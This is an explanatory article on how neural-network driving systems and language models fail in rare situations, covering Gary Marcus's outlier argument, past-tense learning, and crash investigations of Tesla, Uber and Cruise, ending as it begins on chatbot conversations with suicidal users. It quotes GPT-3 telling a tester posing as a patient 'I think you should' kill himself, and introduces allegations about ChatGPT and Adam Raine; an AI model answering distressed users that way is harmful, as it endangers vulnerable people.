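# Failures of language models and driving systems in rare and safety-critical situations

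## The argument about rare cases and the terms it uses

Language models and driving systems handle most situations they meet but sometimes fail badly in unusual ones. In May 2021, a Tesla Model 3 running Autopilot hit an overturned truck in Fontana, California, and the driver died, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal video (transcript on VoiceTube). In a 2020 trial, a tester playing a patient asked the language model GPT-3 "Should I kill myself?" and it replied "I think you should." Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire reported the trial in *Doctor GPT-3*, an article for the medical software company Nabla.

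Autopilot is driver-assistance software that steers and brakes while a human must supervise, and GPT-3 continues a piece of text. People discuss them together largely because Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, attributed both kinds of failure to the same cause. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus (2022), describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, then calls the GPT-3 exchange a case of "the same trap". The trap is "outliers", inputs that differ a lot from the training data. A year later, Marcus predicted in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* that the troubles of driverless cars would reappear in "automated psychiatrists".

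If Marcus is right, the car and the chatbot share a defect that fixing individual failures will not remove. Others attribute the failures to separate, repairable causes, such as a type of image missing from the training data, a poor sensor, a badly chosen training goal, or a careless product decision.

### How a network learns from examples

Both systems rely on neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights usually start random. During training, the network computes an output from an input, and an algorithm compares that output with the right answer and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the outputs are mostly right, even though nobody has written rules for producing them.

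People supply many of the right answers that a car's software learns from. John Bernal, a former Tesla employee, explains in the Wall Street Journal video that the job was to label images so the software could learn what a car, a pedestrian, a lane line or a red light looks like. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of an existing text, and GPT-3 uses 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict it.

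Engineers then check the result with a held-out test, made of cases they did not use to train or repair the system. This guards against plain memorisation, but the test cases may still resemble the training data too closely. Marcus complained in a 2016 interview that machine learning depends on this resemblance.

### Edge cases and the long tail

An edge case, which Marcus usually calls an "outlier", is a situation that is rare in use and unlike most of the training data. In the 2016 interview, Marcus gave snow, rain and a parade as examples. Marcus said driverless cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto, but a crowd filling the street might not fit what the software had stored about individual pedestrians. By 2023 Marcus conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem. Whether a situation is an edge case depends on what a particular system has in its training data, so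 a situation can stop being one.

Each kind of edge case is rare, but there are very many kinds. Suppose there are ten thousand kinds of odd situation on the road and each turns up once in a million trips. Together they turn up about once in a hundred trips, which for a large fleet means every day. These many rare kinds are called the long tail. A reader of one of Marcus's essays preferred that phrase to "outliers" because "outliers" suggests that there are not many of them.

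Two related terms are easily confused with these. Thin data means too few relevant training examples for the system to learn the right response. It is a cause of failure, whereas "edge case" only describes a situation, and a car with enough training data can still fail in an edge case because its camera is blinded. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in use. A car trained in Palo Alto and driven in New York encounters it even in ordinary traffic.

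### World models

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict and act in cases it has not seen. A car's world model might represent a large, solid object in the lane ahead and predict that the object will still be there in three seconds, by which time the car will have reached it.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus uses a stricter definition: "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in the world. For example, a wandering ant tracks its position and so can walk straight home, and a chess program stores the board and updates it after every move. Marcus argues that language models have no such representations. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader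 sent in.

Marcus stresses that nobody can point to where a language model stores what it "knows" about a given person, as one can with a database. This counts heavily against a world model on his definition. It doesn't rule one out on the broader definition, because a representation could be spread across millions of weights and still be used for prediction. Marcus allows a possible exception, a network in which researchers reported finding a representation of the Othello board.

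### Marcus's argument, step by step

The fullest popular statement comes from 2024, when Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, wrote that current machine learning is "lousy at outliers". Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A neural network generalises well to inputs near its training examples and badly to inputs far from them.
2. The world keeps producing situations that lie far from any training example.
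3. A system with an abstract rule, such as "don't run into big things", would cope with those situations anyway, because the rule covers any big thing, familiar or not.
4. Current systems fail in them, sometimes absurdly.
5. So current systems lack the rule and, more broadly, lack an adequate model of the world.

Step 2 must be shown to hold for each failure. An overturned double trailer at night is clearly an unusual sight. But many people have written "I want to kill myself", and it is far from obvious that this sentence was outside the range of GPT-3's training text.

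The argument depends most on step 3. The rule "Don't run into big things" helps only if some part of the system detects a big thing and the result reaches the brakes in time. Marcus gives no equally clear rule for the chatbot. The closest counterpart is the 2025 essay's argument that a chatbot cannot reliably follow its own written instructions, for instance about weapons, because it does not connect the words with a model of biology or of the conversation it is in.

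As a remedy, Marcus proposes hybrids that combine neural networks with general procedures for manipulating symbols, as in algebra. Symbols are codes that stand for things. A calculator uses such procedures, so it multiplies two numbers correctly whether or not anyone has multiplied them before. In August 2025, Marcus wrote that the old problems still lingered in GPT-5.

### The English past tense

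The argument began with English past tenses, which can be regular (*walk*, *walked*) or irregular (*sing*, *sang*). In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a single network that turned the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense for both kinds, without any explicit rule. Pinker and Prince published a long rebuttal in 1988. They estimated that the network ranked the correct form highest for only about 67% of verb stems (recounted in Kirov and Cotterell, 2018, *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*). It also made mistakes that children rarely make, such as *ated* for *ate* and *pang* as the past of *ping*. Pinker and Prince proposed two mechanisms instead, a memory for irregular verbs and the rule "add -ed" for the rest.

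Marcus worked on the question with Steven Pinker in the 1990s. Their favourite examples are sentences like "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". The verb sounds like no other English verb, but speakers who have never heard it know its past tense at once, because the rule depends only on whether the word is a verb. When Sandeep Prasada and Pinker gave the 1986 network odd-sounding invented verbs, it turned *ploanth* into *bro* and *frilg* into *freezled*.

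In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) turned this into a general claim and defined the training space exactly. He described each input as a list of features, each on or off. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if that combination never did, and outside it otherwise.

Marcus then trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When people see a few such examples and are then given a string of ones, they copy it unchanged. The network answered with nine ones and a zero. Changing the number of units or layers, or the learning rate, made no difference. In a second experiment, a network trained on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" could not complete "a blicket is a".

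The explanation lies in the formula by which training adjusts a weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

If an input unit is always at zero, the product is zero, so the unit's weights never change from their random starting values. The error term depends only on the receiving unit's own target and output, so nine output units can learn to copy perfectly without helping the tenth, whose target was always 0. More examples of the same sort do not help either. Marcus argued that a network trained on "an X is an X" for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

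Marcus called the network's answer "a perfectly reasonable induction" from the data, though different from the human one, and said that an architecture that implements operations on variables might avoid the problem. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) adds that some networks can represent an abstract rule such as copying and apply it to any input, depending on how they encode the input.

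The 1998 derivation applies to inputs outside the training space, but the popular argument from 2024 is about inputs "far from the training examples", a looser idea that the derivation does not cover. For example, in a network that reads words sound by sound, *outgorbachev* is roughly inside the training space because it consists of familiar sounds. If the features are pixels, a camera image of an overturned truck is also roughly inside it, since every shade in the image has appeared in other images.

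Later networks did much better on verbs. Kirov and Cotterell took 4,039 English verbs, held out a tenth for testing, and trained a newer type of network that reads and writes one sound at a time. Its two versions got 98.9% and 99.7% of the held-out regular verbs right. They got 28.6% of the held-out irregular verbs right, and their errors were like those children make, such as *throwed*. These results answer the complaint that networks cannot learn the past tense. They are weaker evidence about *outgorbacheved*, because verbs held out at random mostly resemble the rest.

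A correct regular form does not show that a rule produced it. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns with the predictions of two simpler models, one built on rules and one on analogy to stored examples. For regular patterns, both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. But the frequency of individual words also affected GPT-J, even for regular forms, which fits analogy but not a rule. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) gave networks a Spanish task that 107 native speakers had done, producing a third form of an invented verb from two given ones. The networks had learned the pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as people did. That pattern is irregular, though, so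 it belongs to the part of the language that Pinker and Prince assigned to memory.

### Koopman's remark about a Tesla

A 2024 Wall Street Journal video on Tesla crashes connected the earlier argument about verbs to trucks. Commenting in the video on the Fontana crash, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that such systems tend to fail on things like an overturned double trailer that was missing from the training pictures. He said a person would have said that something big was in the middle of the road, but a system without enough examples "may have no idea what's going on". Marcus wrote that everyone commenting on AI should learn the passage by heart, and Pinker remarked that it could have come from one of their joint papers of the 1990s.

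Koopman's words support the first two steps of the argument and the observation that a person would have coped. They describe what tends to go wrong with such systems but don't establish what this car's software computed. They also leave open whether a network could learn the missing rule from more or better data. The video then turns immediately to Tesla's reliance on cameras, where other companies add lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Autopilot Still Sucks Because Elon Only Wants To Use Cameras* quotes the same remark and blames the sensors. The remark about this crash has therefore been used as evidence for both a different kind of AI and a different set of sensors, although its plainest reading is that the system needed more training images of overturned trailers.

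### Two inferences

People often confuse two inferences in this dispute. The first is that a system lacks understanding because it failed in a rare case, as when someone concludes that a car does not understand what a truck is because it hit one. The second is that a system has understanding because its common-case behaviour is good, meaning that it performs well in the situations that make up most of its use or tests. For example, someone might conclude that a car must have some understanding of roads because it has driven well for a million miles.

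Marcus draws the first and rejects the second. When the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that newer models had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists, Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely but denied that this had cured "a lack of cognitive models of the world". Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) quotes the reply. Someone impressed by the million miles may do the reverse, and it is also consistent to reject both.

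Inferences from failure and from success depend on different probabilities. A failure is strong evidence against understanding only if a system that understood would rarely fail in that way. To show this, one must rule out other causes of failure, such as a sensor that missed the obstacle or a product setting that overrode the right response. Success is strong evidence for understanding only if a system without it would rarely succeed. This is hard to show in common cases because, according to step 1 of Marcus's own argument, a network with no general rule will do well in them. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that researchers found a model that gave driving directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy without having formed an accurate internal map of the city.

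## Establishing what happened in a driving crash

Anyone who blames a crash on a missing world model first has to show that the software was driving, that the sensors picked up the obstacle, and that nothing else kept the car from braking. The public has almost none of this information for most US crashes involving driver assistance, only police reports, local news stories, and a federal database in which Tesla, by far the largest contributor, redacts the most useful fields. Investigators have obtained second-by-second logs for a few crashes, which pointed to causes that nobody could have guessed by watching the crash.

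### What a federal crash report contains

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes. Under its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a driver-assistance crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user was struck. The threshold is lower for automated driving, where a tow-away or property damage likely to exceed $1,000 is enough.

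The order defines "engaged" to include a failed attempt to switch the system on. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, such as a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not it has checked the facts. It then has five days to report a serious crash. A report therefore does not establish that the software was driving at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash. At 70 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, which gives the driver enough time to take over and make a mistake.

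Other counts use shorter windows. Tesla publishes safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its driver-assistance system that also handles city streets. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. In a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that dangerous behaviour by the software can force a driver to take over moments before a collision. A short window will miss some of these crashes, while a long one will include some that the driver alone caused. No window avoids both errors, so readers have to check which window a count uses.

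The public files list the company, the car's model and year, the month, the place, the type of road, what the car hit and whether police investigated. They also include a narrative of the crash. One field records which kinds of data exist, such as video, but the files don't include the data. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, lists further limits. First reports may be incomplete, and one crash can produce several reports. Some cars automatically send crash data to their maker, but other makers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. A company with better equipment can therefore appear to have more crashes. Automatic reporting can also miss a severe crash if it destroys the transmitting equipment. The files contain no mileage,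 which matters for estimating crash rates.

Reports can also arrive months after a crash, so the database may be missing recent crashes. Tesla reported a fatal FSD crash of November 28, 2023 seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The delay doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rules, since the deadline runs from the day the company learned of the crash.

### What Tesla redacts

The order lets a company claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its "operational design domain", meaning the conditions the system was designed for. Tesla claims it for all three on virtually every report. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the narrative is blacked out in 99.9% of Tesla's reports. By Electrek's count, Tesla accounts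 for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

Tesla's large share of reported crashes is weak evidence that its software is worse than other companies' software. Electrek notes that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else, and Tesla's cars transmit a lot of data. Tesla's redactions are harder to excuse. According to Electrek, Tesla argues that disclosure would cause it financial harm. Under the order, NHTSA's chief counsel makes the final decision on requests for confidentiality. Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency why it allows Tesla's redactions.

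A reader would want these three fields most. The software version would help show whether the car was running Autopilot or FSD, and whether a later update could have changed the outcome. The design-domain field would show whether the driver was using the system where Tesla advises against it. The narrative could give the order of events. Without these fields, a report shows little more than that a Tesla crashed in a certain place and that some driver-assistance system was on shortly before.

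### How outsiders matched reports to known crashes

Two news organisations have recovered part of the missing information by matching the federal reports with other records. For its 2024 video, The Wall Street Journal collected crash reports from states and compared them with Tesla's federal filings. Tesla had reported more than 1,000 crashes by then, and the Journal reconstructed 222 of them. A Tesla on Autopilot veered suddenly in 44 of these crashes and failed to stop or yield for an obstacle in another 31. Those 31 accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths.

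Together, the two groups make up about a third of the 222 crashes. These are the crashes that reporters could reconstruct, not a random sample, so the shares may not hold for all Tesla crashes. The categories also describe how the car moved rather than why. A car may fail to stop because its cameras were dazzled, because its software misread the image, or because the software recognised the obstacle but braked too late.

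Electrek's project focuses on fatal crashes. Tesla's reports leave the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day unredacted. Electrek converts the time from UTC to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that no other crash that month fits. By October 15, 2026, it had matched Tesla's reports to nine fatal crashes that police and newspapers had described without mentioning driver assistance. In Moraine, Ohio, every news outlet described the car that killed a motorcyclist only as "a sedan". Tesla's report identifies it as a Model X with driver assistance on. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described three more cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

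The matches show that ordinary crash reporting misses the involvement of driver assistance, but not that driver assistance caused any of the nine deaths. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road at 104 mph and hit a park pool. Police suspected a medical episode. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on, but its report doesn't show whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. Two other drivers died in Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, when trucks or cars hit their stationary Model 3s from behind on a highway. The similarity of these two crashes makes a software fault more plausible, but either car could also have stopped because its driver fell ill.

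Electrek infers that FSD was probably running in the Batavia, Illinois, crash because the car was turning left at an intersection, and in the Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, crash because the car had reached a stop sign. These guesses are reasonable but unconfirmed, because Tesla redacted the software version. Electrek also campaigns for Tesla to stop redacting, and it can match only crashes that made the news. Its list is therefore useful for finding cases to investigate, but not for estimating how often driver assistance kills people.

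### The Fontana crash

Steven Hendrickson, a 35-year-old father of two, was driving to work through Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. on May 5, 2021. His Model 3 was on Autopilot when it hit an overturned semi-truck lying across the road. Hendrickson often commuted long distances at night, and his widow, Janelle Hendrickson, said that Autopilot let him worry a little less about the driving.

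The Journal obtained video and partial data from the car and showed them to experts. One of them, Philip Koopman, said the software may never have learned to recognise an overturned double trailer. Tesla gave a different account, saying the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before the impact.

The warnings are mainly evidence about the driver. They suggest that Hendrickson repeatedly had his hands off the wheel, or that the car failed to detect his hands on it. How much this mattered depends on when each warning came, since one given ten seconds before the truck came into view would matter far more than one given twenty minutes earlier. Even a completely inattentive driver would not explain why the software failed to stop for a truck.

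The braking shows that some part of the system reacted to something, which casts some doubt on the idea that the car detected nothing ahead. But a car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet every second, so braking that starts half a second before impact does little to slow it. In its statement, as the Journal reported it, Tesla did not say when the braking began or whether Autopilot or a separate emergency-braking function applied the brakes.

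The Journal's video also covers another 2021 crash, near Los Angeles, for which an anonymous hacker supplied the Tesla's raw data. The data showed that as a crashed pickup truck came into view, one of the car's cameras detected it and another did not. The car still failed to recognise the truck as it got closer, and hit it at full speed. John Bernal, who used to label images for Tesla, said that the cameras were not calibrated properly, so a truck that appeared on the ground in one view could appear several feet ahead or in the air in another. If disagreement between cameras caused the crash, training on more pictures of wrecked pickups might not have prevented it.

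Tesla says it gives owners hundreds of data points, precise to the millisecond, in a readable format. These do not include Autopilot's decisions, which someone has to extract from the car's internal computer. Janelle Hendrickson's lawsuit against Tesla was due for trial in 2025. When the Journal made its video, her lawyers had been waiting more than a year for the car's data, which Tesla said it was still gathering.

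### EA22002: drivers who were not watching

NHTSA can demand data that reporters cannot get. Its defect investigations usually start with a preliminary evaluation and may continue as an engineering analysis, a deeper technical study that can lead to a recall. The largest Autopilot investigation, EA22002, ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and covered about two million cars. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the results.

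The agency analysed 956 crashes and set 489 aside because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. That is about half, and it shows how little a raw count of reported crashes is worth. NHTSA sorted the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number | What NHTSA found |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle | 211 | An attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid or soften the collision |
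| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance | 111 | The driver's own inputs had ended the assistance |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | Tesla recommends against using the system in low-traction conditions |

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much the system encouraged drivers to trust it. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over a lot of the driving. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled all its models equipped with Autopilot to improve the warnings. NHTSA then opened a separate inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked.

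The diagnosis explains why the human failed to prevent the crash, but mostly doesn't explain why the software failed to, which is what Marcus and his critics dispute. For the 211 frontal collisions, the finding that an attentive driver would have had time to respond is compatible with a blinded camera, an unfamiliar obstacle, a software rule that ignored stationary objects, or several of these together.

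In the 111 crashes that followed an accidental disengagement, the car left the road after the steering assistance had gone off. These crashes are evidence about the design of the controls, but they provide very little evidence about how well the software perceived the road. More than half of the 467 crashes were not failures to recognise obstacles.

### EA26002: cameras that could not see

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of FSD in poor visibility after four reported crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and narrowed the suspected defect to FSD's failure to detect that its cameras are impaired and to warn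 the driver properly.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new phase, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. It counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for review. FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

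Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently finding all such crashes. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more crashes than the nine NHTSA found. Tesla also estimated that a software update might have affected three of the nine.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for logs, video and the car's planned path in each crash. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for the visibility software, and why a 2024 update changed an alert about degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Answers were due on August 12. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall or of the investigation closing.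 According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

These requests cover several possible causes: a sensor problem (the lack of radar), insufficient data (too few images of fog) and a poor choice of interface (a silent yellow alert). NHTSA has not decided among them. It describes glare, fog and dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", so the usual explanation, that systems fail on rare obstacles, fits these crashes poorly.

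NHTSA's two diagnoses can also both be true of the same crash. For example, dust may obscure the camera, the software may fail to detect this, no timely alert may sound, and the driver, who has come to trust the car, may be looking elsewhere. EA22002 concentrated on the driver's trust and inattention, and EA26002 concentrates on the failed detection and the late or missing alert.

### Tempe, 2018: detected in time

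On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with experimental automated-driving software and a safety operator at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, obtained the car's logs. Its 2019 report on the crash showed that the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, despite the darkness.

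| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected an object, and the software classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected it, and the software classified it as "other" and treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 | The software classified it as a vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified it as a bicycle |
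| 1.5 | The classification went back to "other", and the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software classified it as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The software began to slow the car and sounded an alarm |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The design of Uber's software explains the log, which would otherwise look like hopeless confusion. The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for several seconds, but after each new classification the software had no record of her movement. Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

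Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. If, when the pause ended, the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software slowed the car gradually and sounded the alarm. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator was looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

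The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An engineer could just as well start with the software discarding Herzberg's earlier positions, since without that flaw the car might have predicted her path several seconds earlier. These explanations are compatible because the NTSB chose the cause that best explained the whole accident, while the engineer wants to learn about the software.

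In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected a big object several seconds before impact, but Marcus's rule "don't run into big things" would have helped only if Uber had allowed the software to act on it at once. The crash still supports part of Marcus's case, because a system that kept a stable representation of one object moving across the road would not have started over each time the label changed.

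### San Francisco, 2023: a misread impact

In the San Francisco crash, on the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report on the crash for the boards of both companies. Cruise released it on January 25, 2024, together with an analysis of the robotaxi's logs by the engineering firm Exponent.

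The robotaxi began to brake but was still travelling at more than 18 mph when it hit the woman. She ended up underneath the car, which then stopped. Up to this point, the Nissan's driver had done most to cause the accident, and even a very good robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her.

The software's next action depended on the type of collision it had registered, and it wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Its programmed response to a minor side collision was to pull out of traffic, which is sensible when two cars have scraped each other. So the robotaxi moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before its final stop. One of its side cameras had her legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

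The main errors in Tempe came in the seconds before the impact, while the software was classifying what was on the road, but the decisive error in San Francisco came after the impact. A record that ended at first contact would have been nearly complete for Tempe but would have missed the worst part of what the robotaxi did in San Francisco. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some sort of impact had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

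Whether the software lacked a world model or had a faulty collision detector depends partly on how one describes the failure. A driver who has just hit a person and can no longer see them knows that the person might be under the car. The software could not infer this because it had no lasting representation of the woman. But it also responded as its designers intended to the type of collision it had registered, and the car would have stayed still if the software had classified the collision correctly.

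The case also shows that a detailed log does not protect anyone if the company's reports leave out what the log recorded. Cruise's first public account and its first report to NHTSA under the standing order both described the collision but omitted the dragging. Anyone relying on the NHTSA report would have thought that a robotaxi had been drawn into someone else's accident and had stopped. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting, and in a settlement with federal prosecutors it admitted to submitting a false report.

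### Katy, 2026: the driver's first account

At about 8 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a compulsory turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software (FSD) was on, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Because the weather was dry and it was still daylight, the crash looked like an unusually clear failure of the software.

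Within days, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI work, gave a different account on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and kept pressing after the crash. At that stage, readers had only the accounts of the driver, who faced possible charges, and Tesla, which faced possible liability.

The NTSB's preliminary findings supported Tesla. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026), released on July 15, cites data recovered from the car showing that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

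The driver correctly said that FSD was on, but people took this to mean that it was in control. A federal crash report would record the same fact, since the order's criterion is whether the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. This is a serious problem for Electrek's list, because any of its nine matches could be a crash like the one in Katy, with FSD on but not in control. Only the redacted narrative or the car's own data could show whether it was.

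Pedal data show the accelerator's position but not why the driver pressed it. The driver may have mistaken it for the brake, fallen ill, acted on purpose, or reacted to something the car did first. The NTSB says all aspects of the crash remain under investigation, and it has not yet named a probable cause. When the NTSB (2021) announced a preliminary report on an earlier Tesla crash, near Spring, Texas, it warned against drawing conclusions about the cause from that report.

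Electrek also complains that Tesla released the details of the Katy crash, where they cleared its software, but withholds them for other crashes. The NTSB's data indicate that Tesla was right about Katy. But if a company discloses data only when they help it, the disclosed cases will make its software look better than it is, even if each disclosure is true.

### What a record must contain before a cause can be named

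The crashes suggest a minimum set of facts. Each entry in this table separates explanations that look the same from outside the car.

| What the record must show | What it separates | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Which system and software version was on, second by second | Software in control, or a driver who had taken over | Katy, the Electrek matches |
| The driver's steering, pedals and gaze | A failure of the software, of supervision, or of both | Katy, Tempe, EA22002 |
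| Raw data from every sensor | An obstacle that the sensors missed, or one that the software misread | The Los Angeles pickup, EA26002 |
| What the software detected, how it classified it and where it expected it to go | An unfamiliar object, or a familiar one that the software lost track of | Tempe |
| What the software planned, and when it told the car to brake or steer | No recognition of the danger, or recognition without timely action | Tempe, Fontana |
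| Every alert, with its time and form | A driver who ignored a warning, or one who never got a useful one | Fontana, EA26002 |
| Everything until the car finally stopped | The first collision, or a later decision that made it worse | San Francisco |

All of these need to be timed on a common clock. "The car began braking" and "the driver had 19 warnings" explain little without times. In Tempe, the gap between 5.6 seconds and 0.2 seconds before impact is most of the explanation.

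Even a complete log is not enough to explain a crash. The Tempe log showed that the labels kept changing, but investigators needed to know how Uber had built the software to understand why those changes were so harmful. Blaming a crash on too little training data also requires knowing what was in the training set, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla to count its images of fog, glare and dust. Someone other than the manufacturer has to be able to check this information, as the first reports from Cruise showed.

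For Fontana, the public evidence falls well short of this standard. It shows that Autopilot was on and the car hit an overturned truck. Tesla also reported 19 warnings and some braking. The public does not know when the software first detected the truck, what it classified the truck as, whether the cameras agreed, or how long before the impact the braking began. The available evidence is consistent with Koopman's explanation, but also with a calibration fault like the one Bernal described, or with software that detected the truck and, like Uber's, waited too long to act.

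## Establishing what happened in conversations with suicidal users

A chatbot conversation leaves a better record than most car crashes, because the log contains every word the user and the chatbot wrote. But in the best-known cases the public has seen only parts of the logs, mostly passages that families' lawyers quoted in lawsuits. Even a complete log doesn't establish how the chatbot's messages affected the user.

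### The Nabla test of 2020

In the exchange that Marcus made famous, Nabla's tester was playing a patient, so nobody was in danger. The tester wrote "I want to kill myself", and GPT-3 replied that it was sorry to hear that and could help. It later agreed that the patient should die.

At the time of the Nabla test, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text but not yet to deal with users in distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) dates that kind of training to early 2023, more than two years after the test. GPT-3 might have produced "I can help you with that" in its strange first reply simply because the phrase follows so many requests in customer-service writing. This is a guess, but it requires no assumption about what GPT-3 understood of death.

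GPT-3 also chose its words partly at random, so the same question could get different answers. Marcus admits in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that no particular example from such a system is therefore sure to be "perfectly solid". The Nabla exchange shows that the raw model could give this answer, but not how often it did.

The deaths that led to lawsuits against OpenAI occurred about five years later. By then, OpenAI had trained its models to respond to suicidal users, so a complete lack of such training cannot explain what happened.

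### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. They sued OpenAI on August 26. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), describes in unusual detail how the conversations developed. Adam started in September 2024 with questions about geometry and chemistry, and by late autumn he was writing about his feelings. The table lists the parents' allegations, which rest on passages their lawyers selected.

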